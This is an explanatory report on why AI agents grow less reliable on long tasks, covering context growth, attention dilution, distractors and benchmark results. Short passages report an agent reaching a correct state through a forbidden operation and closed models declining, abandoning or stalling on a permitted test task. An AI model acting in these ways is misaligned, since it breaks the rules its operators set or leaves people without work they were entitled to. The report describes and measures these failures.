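# Task scope, context breadth and the reliability of AI agents on long tasks

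## What a long task asks of an AI agent

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Companies use them to write software, handle customer requests and keep accounts. A short task may take two or three passes through the loop and a long one hundreds, and agents tend to become less reliable as tasks get longer. Engineers often respond by narrowing the task. They split it into pieces, show the model less text at a time, or restrict what the agent may do. Whether this makes an agent safer, or only more productive, depends on why long tasks fail, and the possible reasons are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together.

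### One task, step by step

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of test tasks for accounting agents, built at the company Mercor. One of the published tasks is set in a fictional law firm that is closing its books for December. Law firms often pay costs on a client's behalf and recover the money later. Such a payment, called a client cost advance, belongs in the books as an asset because the client owes the money, while the firm's own running costs belong among its expenses. The agent receives a request of about 80 words to reconcile the firm's list of advances with the general ledger, the master record of all its accounts, and find any costs recorded in the wrong place. It has to find the evidence itself, without a list of files.

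The software around the model, called the harness, turns this request into a run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an accounting agent works similarly. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that represent words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. If the reply contains a tool call, such as an instruction to open a spreadsheet, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the earlier text, and sends everything to the model again. A reply without a tool call counts as the final answer and ends the loop. A step is one decision by the model together with its result.

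In the run that Benchek and colleagues print, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 took 19 steps and made 41 tool calls. It listed the files, then at step 3 opened five sheets of the workbook on cost advances. Next it went to the year-end balances and a summary of one client's settlement, and later it filtered the ledger for that client's case. At step 13 it ran a short script to look for similar costs in other cases. It concluded that the balances matched and that only a few labels needed correcting. In fact, the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an advance. The model had found the bills but never opened the addendum that specified how to treat them.

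### What fills the context

A model's context is all the text it receives for one call. In Codex, according to Bolin, the context starts with general instructions, a definition of every tool and its arguments, and a description of the agent's permissions (which folders it may write to and when it must ask for approval). The user's standing instructions follow, then a few facts about the computer, and then the request. After each step, the harness adds the model's reasoning, its tool call and whatever the tool returned. The model therefore works from its own earlier text as well as from the evidence, and any early mistake stays in the context.

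Benchek and colleagues give the accounting agent 91 tools, so it has a lot to keep track of before it opens any files. The average task requires 7.5 files, which the agent must find among the company's other records. Their harness also adds a running count of the remaining steps and tokens.

Because each call contains everything that came before, the total grows much faster than the number of steps. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a comparison of tool designs for coding agents, counts the input over a run of $T$ steps by adding up the contexts sent at every step:

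$$\text{total input} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( q + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} (a_i + o_i) \Big)$$

where $q$ is the length of the original task in tokens, $a_i$ the length of what the model produced at step $i$, and $o_i$ the length of what the tool returned. To see what this means in practice, take some invented but plausible figures. Suppose the opening text has 20,000 tokens, and each step adds 500 tokens of the model's own output and 2,000 tokens of tool results. The context at step $t$ is then $20{,}000 + 2{,}500(t-1)$ tokens.

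| Step | Tokens in the context at that step | Input tokens processed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 42,500 | 312,500 |
| 50 | 142,500 | 4,062,500 |
| 100 | 267,500 | 14,375,000 |

Over 100 steps the model has written 50,000 tokens and the tools have returned 200,000, yet the model has processed more than 14 million tokens of input. Going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies that total by about 3.5, and for very long runs, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples it. Providers reduce the cost by caching, which stores the work already done on an unchanged opening stretch of text, but *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that caching leaves the number of tokens the same. For reliability, the middle column probably matters more than the bill. At step 100 the model has to choose its next action based on 267,500 tokens, of which the accountant's request makes up little more than 100.

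In real runs, the context grows less evenly than this. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced one coding run round by round. Opening files and running tests brought in large blocks of new text, while planning rounds added mostly the model's own writing. In the accounting case, one big ledger export could easily add more text than twenty ordinary steps.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in and produce in one call. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The invented run would reach that input limit after about 360 steps. The smallest window listed for the models Benchek and colleagues compared is 256,000 tokens, which the same run would outgrow after about 95 steps. At that point a harness can replace the earlier text with a summary,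 which engineers call compaction. A limit on total tokens can stop a run before it fills the window. The accounting tasks allow 500 steps and 5 million tokens, and if every resent token counts, the invented run would reach the token limit at step 57.

### Four quantities that grow together

*Context length* is the number of tokens the model receives for one call. *Context breadth* is how much varied material the context holds beyond what the current step needs, such as other clients' bills, an outdated policy or the output of a search that found nothing useful. The number of *dependent steps* is how many decisions build on the results of earlier ones. The *range of systems* includes every system the agent may use, whether to read a folder, post entries in the ledger or pay a supplier.

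In an ordinary long run all four rise at once. Nothing forces them to, though, and it is easy to think of bookkeeping tasks where one is large and the others are small:

- Length: adding up a single list of payments that runs to 200,000 tokens, where every line counts and the model answers in one step.
- Breadth: picking the policy that applies from three short ones, two of them out of date.
- Dependent steps: carrying a balance through 300 adjustments, when the harness shows the model only the current balance and the next adjustment.
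- Range of systems: one decision, on a one-page invoice, by an agent that can release the payment itself.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, draws a related distinction between long horizons, long context and long-term memory. A task has a long horizon if it needs many sequential decisions. Long context is a property of the model, and long-term memory is a property of the whole system. Any of these can occur without the others. For instance, an agent can complete a very long task with a short context if its harness summarizes aggressively.

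Neither clock time nor the number of tool calls is a good measure of how many dependent steps a task has. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders spare parts and may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods. The task lasts most of a month but contains only short bursts of activity. The wait can still cause problems, since the supplier may raise the price in the meantime. In the accounting run, the 41 tool calls overstate the length of the chain of decisions, because the model opened five sheets of one workbook in a single step and none of those calls depended on another.

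Suppose a researcher compares tasks of 20 steps with tasks of 100 steps and finds that agents complete fewer of the long ones. On the long tasks, the model had more text in its context, more of that text was irrelevant, and more decisions rested on earlier decisions. Any of these differences could explain the result, and each suggests a different fix. If the length of the context is the cause, shortening it should help even when the removed text was harmless. If misleading documents are the cause, they have to be filtered out, but the context can stay long. If errors carry over from step to step, checks between steps might catch them, while trimming the context would do little. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it changes one quantity and holds the others fixed, for example by replacing neutral filler with an outdated policy of the same length.

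Difficulty is a further complication, because long tasks are often harder. An agent might complete 90% of easy tasks, using 20 steps each, and 40% of hard tasks, using 100 steps each. Across all the tasks, more steps would go with worse results, yet allowing extra steps could still raise both rates. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. To avoid it, Benchek and colleagues run every task at every spending limit and compare each task's results across the limits. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on everyday and office tasks, including finance and procurement. In one condition, the agent has the correct information from the start. In the other, it starts with an outdated version of one item and receives an explicit correction when it first uses that item. The final task is the same in both conditions, so a difference in outcome points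 to the correction, apart from chance variation between runs.

These factors can't always be separated cleanly, because removing steps from a task usually changes the task, and almost any document that adds breadth also adds some length.

### Average success, reliability and harm

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs on the same ten tasks. Agent A always completes nine of the tasks and never completes the tenth, while Agent B completes each task 90% of the time. An average success rate doesn't show this difference, which is a central complaint in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The difference matters a lot to a firm, which can give A's tenth task to a person but has to check everything B does.

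Two measures show the difference. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k equals $p^k$. With eight attempts, agent A scores 90% on both measures, while agent B scores almost 100% on pass@8 and 43% on pass^8. Pass^k measures reliability in the sense of success every time. This is a demanding standard, because a firm that needs twelve correct monthly closes in a row would have only about a 28% chance of getting them from agent B.

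Rabanser and colleagues also score consistency separately, as the average over tasks of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. Agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.64. An agent that fails every time also gets 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

Harm is a separate matter from task failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as "calling tools, modifying state, and adapting based on intermediate results", and most of the potential for harm lies in modifying state. In the law firm's case, the agent only wrote a message, so a careful reader could still correct its failure to catch the $23,500. If the agent had been allowed to post entries, a similar misjudgment would have altered the books, and if it had been allowed to make payments, it could have moved money. An agent can also do harm while completing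 its task, by reaching the correct final state through a forbidden operation, which is why Zhu and colleagues score completion separately from obedience to the rules.

Even plain failures vary widely in their stakes, a difference that pass/fail scoring does not record. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), of the company Avenza Cloud, estimate the cost of mistakes by agents that audit Brazilian tax filings. For defects that take judgment to find, they set the expected cost of a miss at $1.75\,p\,v$, where $v$ is the amount involved, $p$ is the probability that the tax authority acts, and the factor 1.75 covers the tax itself plus a 75% fine. A false alarm costs 250 reais of professional time. At their middle assumption of $p = 0.15$, missing an item of 40,000 reais costs 10,500 reais, while missing one of 400 reais costs 105, less than a false alarm.

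Rabanser and colleagues similarly define safety as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes failures that are mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole sequence of actions as well as the result. Of the four quantities, the range of systems affects severity most directly because it limits how much damage a wrong answer can do, though it may have little effect on whether the agent gets the answer right.

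### What narrowing might change

An engineer could narrow the law firm's task by dividing it. One model call reads the firm's rules on cost advances, then a separate sub-agent (an agent with its own context) checks each client's case, and a last call combines the findings. Every context is now shorter and holds less stray material, the chains of dependent steps are shorter, and no sub-agent needs permission to post anything. Much of the appeal is that all four quantities change at once, but this also means that an improvement would not show which change produced it.

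Dividing the work among sub-agents creates new places for errors. A programmer or another model has to decide which documents each sub-agent receives. In the printed run, the model overlooked an addendum it could have opened. If the harness gives a sub-agent only the bills and the ledger lines, the sub-agent can't open the addendum however well it works, and the error lies in the selection of documents instead of the reading. Two sub-agents may both miss a bill that covers two clients. The last call receives summaries, so it may miss a contradiction that is visible only in the details. Withholding permission to post stops the agent from entering errors in the ledger, but a person who trusts a wrong report can still post the wrong entry by hand.

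Narrowing a task may remove the causes of failure, or it may move them into choosing the pieces, handing work over and combining the results. High success rates on the pieces alone don't show which has happened. A fair test compares the whole system, including planning and merging, with a single agent that does the same whole task using the same model and a comparable number of tokens. It also needs to measure separately how often the result is right and how much damage the wrong runs do, since a change could easily improve one without changing the other.

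## How longer inputs lower accuracy

Of the four quantities that grow together in a long run, length is the easiest to vary by itself, because a researcher can add text to the input without changing the question. Engineers call the resulting fall in accuracy context rot. In 2025 it appeared in nearly every model that researchers tested. By late 2026 most of it had disappeared in the strongest models on tests that require finding a passage. Accuracy still drops a lot on tests that require a model to work through everything it reads, although the most detailed evidence of this comes from open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) with their reasoning switched off.

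### How attention spreads over more text

A language model picks out relevant text through a calculation called attention. Before it produces a token, it compares the current position with every token already in the context and computes a score for each, with higher scores for closer matches. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information held at each token. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and the context has $n$ tokens, the weight of token $i$ is

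$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential turns a modest difference in score into a large difference in weight. But since the weights add up to 1, every token added to the context, even an irrelevant one, slightly reduces the weight of all the others.

A toy calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose one token holds the needed fact and its score is exactly 8 higher than each of the others. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, that token counts as much as 2,981 ordinary ones. Among 1,000 tokens it gets $2{,}981/(2{,}981+999)$, or about 75% of the weight. Among 100,000 tokens it gets $2{,}981/(2{,}981+99{,}999)$, or about 3%, even though it still has the highest score. This loss of weight to irrelevant tokens is called attention dilution.

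| Tokens in the context | Weight on the relevant token if its lead is 8 | Lead it would need for 75% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

The required lead grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, so a model that learns to produce larger leads on long texts can offset the dilution. The toy calculation also omits factors that help real models. Relevant information usually covers more than one token, and in a text of 100,000 tokens, ten with a lead of 8 would together get 23% of the weight. Unrelated filler also partly cancels out in the average. If every token's information is equally strong and the filler points in random directions, 99,999 filler tokens would have 97% of the weight but together contribute only about a tenth as much as a single relevant token with a lead of 8.

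A model calculates attention in many heads in each of dozens of layers, and later layers can amplify a fact that one head detects only weakly. In some designs, a head attends only to nearby tokens or a small selection of tokens, which keeps $n$ low however long the context is.

These escapes only partly prevent the loss of accuracy, because real filler isn't random. Lines in a ledger resemble one another, so some irrelevant ones will score nearly as high as the relevant one, and their contributions add up instead of cancelling. The model also has to learn to score relevant text well above the rest over long distances, and it probably gets less training in this than in handling short texts. How much accuracy a given model loses therefore has to be measured by experiment.

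### The first tests

The earliest widely used test was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The model must answer a question about one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long stretch of unrelated text (the haystack). Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. The question shares words with the needle, so a model can succeed largely by matching words, and newer models soon had nearly perfect scores.

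In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the set. Accuracy was highest when the document was at the beginning or the end, and lowest when it was in the middle.

In NoLiMa (2025), Modarressi and colleagues removed the words that the question and the needle had shared. In one example, the model must say which character has been to Helsinki, but the needle mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Models did significantly worse on such questions as the text grew. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that 72.4% of the question-needle pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so the test measures more than the ability to match text without shared words. Chroma sells retrieval software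 for AI applications and has a commercial interest in showing that models do worse with long inputs, but it released all the code needed to repeat its experiments.

### Eighteen models and a fixed question

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, and aimed to vary only the length of the input. One of its questions asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight answers to this question, called needles, some in nearly the same words as the question and some much less direct. It placed a needle in either Paul Graham's essays or a set of research papers, after checking that the text contained no other answer. It tested each combination of needle and text at eight input lengths, up to the model's maximum, and with the needle in eleven positions.

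Chroma used embedding models to measure how closely each needle resembled its question. These models turn sentences into lists of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Chroma compared the lists by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, and averaged the scores from five models. The needles on writing advice scored between 0.445 and 0.775.

With short inputs, the stronger models did well even on the least similar needles, so the questions were not too hard for them. As the filler grew, accuracy fell for all needles, and faster for the dissimilar ones. This matters for agents because the requests they receive rarely use the same words as the evidence. For example, the law firm's accountant asked about costs recorded in the wrong place, and a bill from an outside lawyer is unlikely to contain any of those words.

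The needle's position made no notable difference in this experiment, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*. The results don't really conflict, since that paper tested older models and hid the answer among documents of the same kind. Chroma limits the finding to its needle task, and position did matter in another of its experiments.

Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the haystack into random order, and all 18 models did better with the shuffled text. This is surprising, because a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. Chroma offers no mechanism for the result, which is hard to explain by length alone because shuffling leaves the number of tokens practically unchanged. Sentences that almost answered the question lowered accuracy further, but that is mainly an effect of the text's content rather than its length.

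A more realistic comparison used 306 questions about chat histories. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering helped with both versions but did not eliminate the difference. When given the full history and asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't include the dates. Some of the drop in accuracy must come from text in the long histories that looks relevant but isn't.

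Chroma's last experiment involved no searching. The model had to copy a sequence that repeated one word and contained a single odd one, such as "apples" among hundreds of "apple". A few lines of ordinary code could do this perfectly. The sequences ran from 25 to 10,000 words, and Chroma scored each copy by how many changes it would take to turn it into the original. The models copied steadily less accurately as the sequences got longer, and they were best at putting the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. They often repeated the common word until they hit the output limit. At 5,000 words, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach, and Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce unrelated strings of characters in sequences of 500 to 750 words.

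Copying differs from the needle task because the output grows with the input. When the model writes the thousandth word, it is also reading 999 words of its own output, any of which may be wrong. The copying results therefore can't show how much of the decline comes from a long input and how much from a long output.

### When the model can recite the evidence

A model might fail on a long input because it never finds the evidence, or because it uses the evidence badly after finding it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these two causes. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into the evidence and the question, and put filler between them. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, short programming tasks, and sums of three variables chosen from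 a list of 50. In a separate call, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, as well as it did with short inputs, but it answered them 24.2% less accurately. The recitation test was a separate call, so it shows that the model can find the evidence when told to recite it, but doesn't guarantee that the model attends to the same text when told to solve the problem.

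To minimize distraction from the filler, Du and colleagues then put 30,000 blank spaces between the evidence and the question. Accuracy still dropped by at least 7% on every task for Llama and for Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model. They next masked the filler, which forces its attention weights to zero, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. Llama's score on the variable sums fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens, and Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 64.5% to 49.4%.

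Dilution can't explain the losses under masking, because the filler had no weight. The remaining difference from the short problem is distance, since the evidence sits 30,000 positions before the question. Du and colleagues connect this with earlier research suggesting that training leaves models biased in how they handle position. In another experiment, they moved the evidence next to the question and put all the blank spaces in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The distance was normal in that experiment, but the model could attend to the blanks, so dilution could have played a part. No experiment in the paper removes both distance and dilution, and what Du and colleagues call the effect of length alone probably has at least two causes.

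Shortening the input recovered much of the loss. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant evidence from the long text, then solve the problem in a new call that contained only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its score on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The same procedure raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so a small part of the benefit seems to come from restating the problem.

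Two small models had these large losses. The bigger commercial models of the time lost much less accuracy when given blank filler. At 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 point on exam questions and nothing on the variable sums. Gemini 2.0 did better on school mathematics with the filler than without it. (The published table gives Claude identical figures for the variable sums and the programming tasks, probably because of a copying error, so it seems safer to ignore the Claude results.) Even in 2025, the accuracy lost to length alone varied a lot between models, and on some tasks it was close to zero.

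### What the best models of 2026 can find

Developers now mostly report a harder search test called MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) describes OpenAI's public version. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short texts. Several requests are identical, such as "write a poem about tapirs", but each gets a different reply. At the end, the model must reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs, with a random string of characters in front of it. The eight-needle version has eight identical requests, so the model must track their order as well as find them.

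A program scores how similar the reply is to the correct text, and gives 0 if the random string is missing. A wrong poem can still get part of the score because two poems about tapirs share some text, so an average of 73.8% doesn't mean that the model chose correctly 73.8% of the time. If a wrong poem typically got 20% (an invented figure), that average would correspond to about 67% correct choices.

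Scores on this test have risen quickly. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) called the eight-needle version the most stringent test of long-context retrieval and reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at 1 million tokens. In September, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, up from 73.8% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On inputs half that long, Astra scored 100%.

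Google and Anthropic have published other long-context results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which describes a fast, cheaper model from July 2026, reports results on Google's own version of MRCR. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives the figures for its predecessor. For Anthropic's models, the website Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's system card on a different test, GraphWalks. The input is filled with a network of randomly named points, and the model must trace connections from a starting point using breadth-first search.

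| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's MRCR v2, eight needles | 100.0% (256K–512K tokens) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's MRCR v2, eight needles | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's MRCR v2, eight needles | 91.8% (128K, average) | 54.0% (1M) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google's MRCR v2, eight needles | 77.3% (128K, average) | 26.6% (1M) |
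| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |

Only rows that share a test are comparable. The Gemini and OpenAI figures come from different tests at different lengths, so they don't show that Google is behind OpenAI. The GraphWalks figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct points that the model lists with the share of its listed points that are correct. Within each pair, the newer or stronger model scores higher at both lengths, and its score drops less between them. For OpenAI's models, the drop shrank from 17.7 points to 3.7. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced successors to these models in November 2026.

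The programmer Simon Willison wrote that with Astra's scores OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's ongoing challenges. That seems right for finding a passage. The invented accounting run from earlier has 267,500 tokens in its context at step 100, which is within the range where Astra scored 100%. If an agent built on Astra overlooked a document it had already opened, context length would no longer be the obvious explanation.

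Two features of the test limit this conclusion. OpenAI's figures are each model's best at any level of reasoning effort, and a company may run its agents at a cheaper setting. More importantly, MRCR prompts specify exactly what to look for, whereas the law firm's agent had to work out for itself that it needed to look for an addendum.

### Finding facts and using them

The GraphWalks results suggest that a model can find things in a long input and still struggle to work with them. At 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 79.4 on the breadth-first search but, according to Agentpedia, 97.5 on a second set of questions about inputs of the same length. Those questions ask only for a point's parents, the points that link directly to it, so the model has to find the right links but doesn't have to follow a chain of them. The contrast is weaker evidence about length itself because, as Chroma notes,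 a longer GraphWalks input means a bigger network to search, which makes the breadth-first task harder.

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, test the use of information more directly. The authors, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, start from an agent that has to check 20,000 lines of invoices against purchase orders. If the final ledger is wrong, the overall result won't show whether the agent misread the terms, miscalculated, skipped an invoice, or slipped by one line and got everything after it wrong. Their test, Long-Transduction, consists of very simple operations that the model must repeat for every record in a long input:

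- solving a short sum
- sorting a few identifiers
- replacing codes with the words they stand for
- rearranging or filling in a table

A record counts as correct only if it matches the expected output exactly. The shortest documents, which Willette and colleagues call 4K, have about 2,000 tokens of input and require about 2,000 tokens of output. The longest, called 128K, have about 65,000 tokens of input and require about 61,000 of output. Each model processed 240 documents at each length.

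Seven open-weight models completed the whole test. Their accuracy fell by 62.8% on average from the shortest documents to the longest. This is a relative figure, and the models differ a lot:

| Model | Records correct at 4K | Records correct at 128K | Relative fall | Documents without any error at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 39% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 50% | 11 of 240 |
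| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 81% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 95% | 0 of 240 |

Even the best model, DeepSeek, finished only 17.1% of the longest documents without a mistake. This is a strict standard, because a document can contain thousands of records and even a tiny error rate adds up. The share of correct records is a better measure of how well a model works at a given length.

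That share depends heavily on the operation. In the longest documents, DeepSeek got 96.1% of the sums right but only 26.2% of the table records. So even at a length of 128K, a model can do simple work accurately for tens of thousands of tokens. Accuracy falls when the work at each record is more demanding, or when the model has to keep its place without help. Willette and colleagues tested the second case by removing the numbers that label each record. At the longest length, average accuracy fell by 16.2% on the sums, 64.3% on the sorting and 66.4% on the codes.

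In the sorting task, models often produced a correctly sorted list with the wrong identifiers, which suggests that they kept applying the rule after they had stopped reading the right record. Finding information and using it are therefore harder to separate than they seem, because a model that performs an operation thousands of times must also find the right place thousands of times. A near-perfect score on a test with one search per input, like MRCR, is weak evidence that a model can do this. Without labels, part of the loss in accuracy comes from the scoring, because the program matches answers to records by their order and a single skipped line can make every later answer count as wrong.

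These numbers can't be applied directly to the agents that companies use in late 2026. Willette and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever a model allowed it, used the lowest reasoning setting for DeepSeek, and told every model not to think. Reasoning raised scores on long inputs in Chroma's chat-history experiment, so it might well do so here. Willette and colleagues also left out closed models, because in trial runs those models often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. As a result, there is no Long-Transduction score for a model like Astra.

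The models also had no tools. An accounting agent that needs to add up 20,000 lines can write a short script to do it, much as Muse Spark 1.1 used a script to look for similar costs across the law firm's cases. Long-Transduction is more informative about work that a script can't easily do, such as judging from each payment's description whether it is an advance or an expense, although the test itself contains no such judgments.

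The required output also grows with the input. The model must write about 30 times as much for a 128K document as for a 4K one, so it performs many more operations and reads far more of its own earlier answers. The 62.8% fall includes the effects of this extra work as well as those of the longer input. To isolate the effect of input length, an experimenter could keep the number of records fixed and pad the document with text the model should ignore, as Chroma did with its needles.

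## How irrelevant and misleading material lowers accuracy

Most of the filler in the length experiments was unrelated to the question. Much of the extra text in the law firm's files would be harder to ignore. Some of the extra text is unrelated, like the office lease, but some resembles the evidence, like another client's bill from the same outside lawyer. Researchers use the term "distractor" for text that looks like the needed information but is wrong for the question. Other text conflicts with the correct instructions, like last year's rules on cost advances, which are still in the same folder as this year's.

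*The State of Context Engineering* (2026) revisits four categories of failure that its author, the writer and startup founder Drew Breunig, first proposed in 2025. Two apply here. *Context confusion* is when superfluous information lowers the quality of a response, and *context clash* is when information or tools in the context conflict. The categories are useful for describing failures, but they come from a practitioner's experience and include no measurements. Confusion also covers both filler and distractors, which differ a lot in how much harm they do.

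### Four near-misses

Chroma tested distractors with its question about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The true sentence gives the advice as writing every week. Chroma also wrote four false leads, each of which fails the question on one point:

| Near-miss | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The best tip from a college professor was to write every day | Wrong person |
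| The worst advice from a college classmate was to write each essay in five styles | Worst, not best |
| The best advice from a classmate was to write each essay in three styles, but this was in high school | Wrong school |
| The narrator used to think the best advice from a college classmate was to write each essay in four styles | Out of date |

The true sentence closely resembled the question, and models generally found it at all lengths when it was the only candidate. Chroma then inserted either one near-miss or all four at random places in the input. One near-miss lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The four sentences total only about 80 words, so the added length can't explain the loss. However, the same near-misses lowered accuracy more in longer inputs.

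When the haystack consisted of research papers, the high-school sentence lowered accuracy the most. When models answered wrongly, they most often gave the advice from that sentence or the "worst advice" sentence. It isn't clear why, since the out-of-date sentence also matches the question almost perfectly until its last few words but did less harm.

Model families also failed in different ways. Claude models gave the fewest made-up answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer, which made them score lower than older Claude models on the full histories in Chroma's chat history experiment. GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often confidently. Both kinds of response count as failures in an accuracy score, but an accountant who is told that the agent found nothing can still look for the answer, and may enter a confident wrong answer in the books.

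### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic

Arithmetic problems allow tighter control because the experimenter knows exactly which facts the answer depends on. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early test, GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 easy school problems that a model could already solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. By varying features such as the sentence's topic and the size of its number, they produced 58,052 versions. The added sentence noticeably lowered the accuracy of the models of the time. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) later described these distractors as easy in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

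A later test, GSM-DC, varies the number of irrelevant facts. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate each problem from a network of quantities, only some of which are needed for the answer. In one example, the Arts Campus has three T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets, which is $(3+1)\times 4 = 16$, recorded as 1 because the test uses arithmetic modulo 5. Two more sentences, about the Engineering Campus's supermarkets and the Arts Campus's seafood shops, are irrelevant.

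Yang and colleagues added between 1 and 15 irrelevant facts to each problem and counted the working as correct only if every equation was right and every step used only quantities the model had already defined. On five-step problems, increasing the number of irrelevant facts from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on final answers fell less. Fifteen short sentences add at most a few hundred tokens, so the drop is again mostly due to their content rather than their length.

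The effect was larger on problems with more steps. Yang and colleagues summarize this with a power law in which the error rate grows as $m^{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of irrelevant facts. They put Grok's $\delta$ at 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The five-step value doesn't fit their own step scores. It implies that 15 irrelevant facts produce about 3.8 times as many errors as one, but Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. I trust the finding that the effect grows with the number of steps more than I trust the formula.

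*DAGGER* (2026) presents a newer test in Bengali. Its irrelevant quantities concern the same people and events as the problem, so a model can't screen them out by topic.

### Reasoning models

None of the six models in GSM-DC was trained to reason at length before answering. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with this training, all from 2025, on 11 sets of tasks. They ran each task with nothing added, with an unrelated document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a distractor that another model had written for that task. The table shows results for three of the models on competition mathematics, questions that require combining several documents, and customer service for a simulated shop.

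| Model | Task | Nothing added | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Customer service | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mathematics | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
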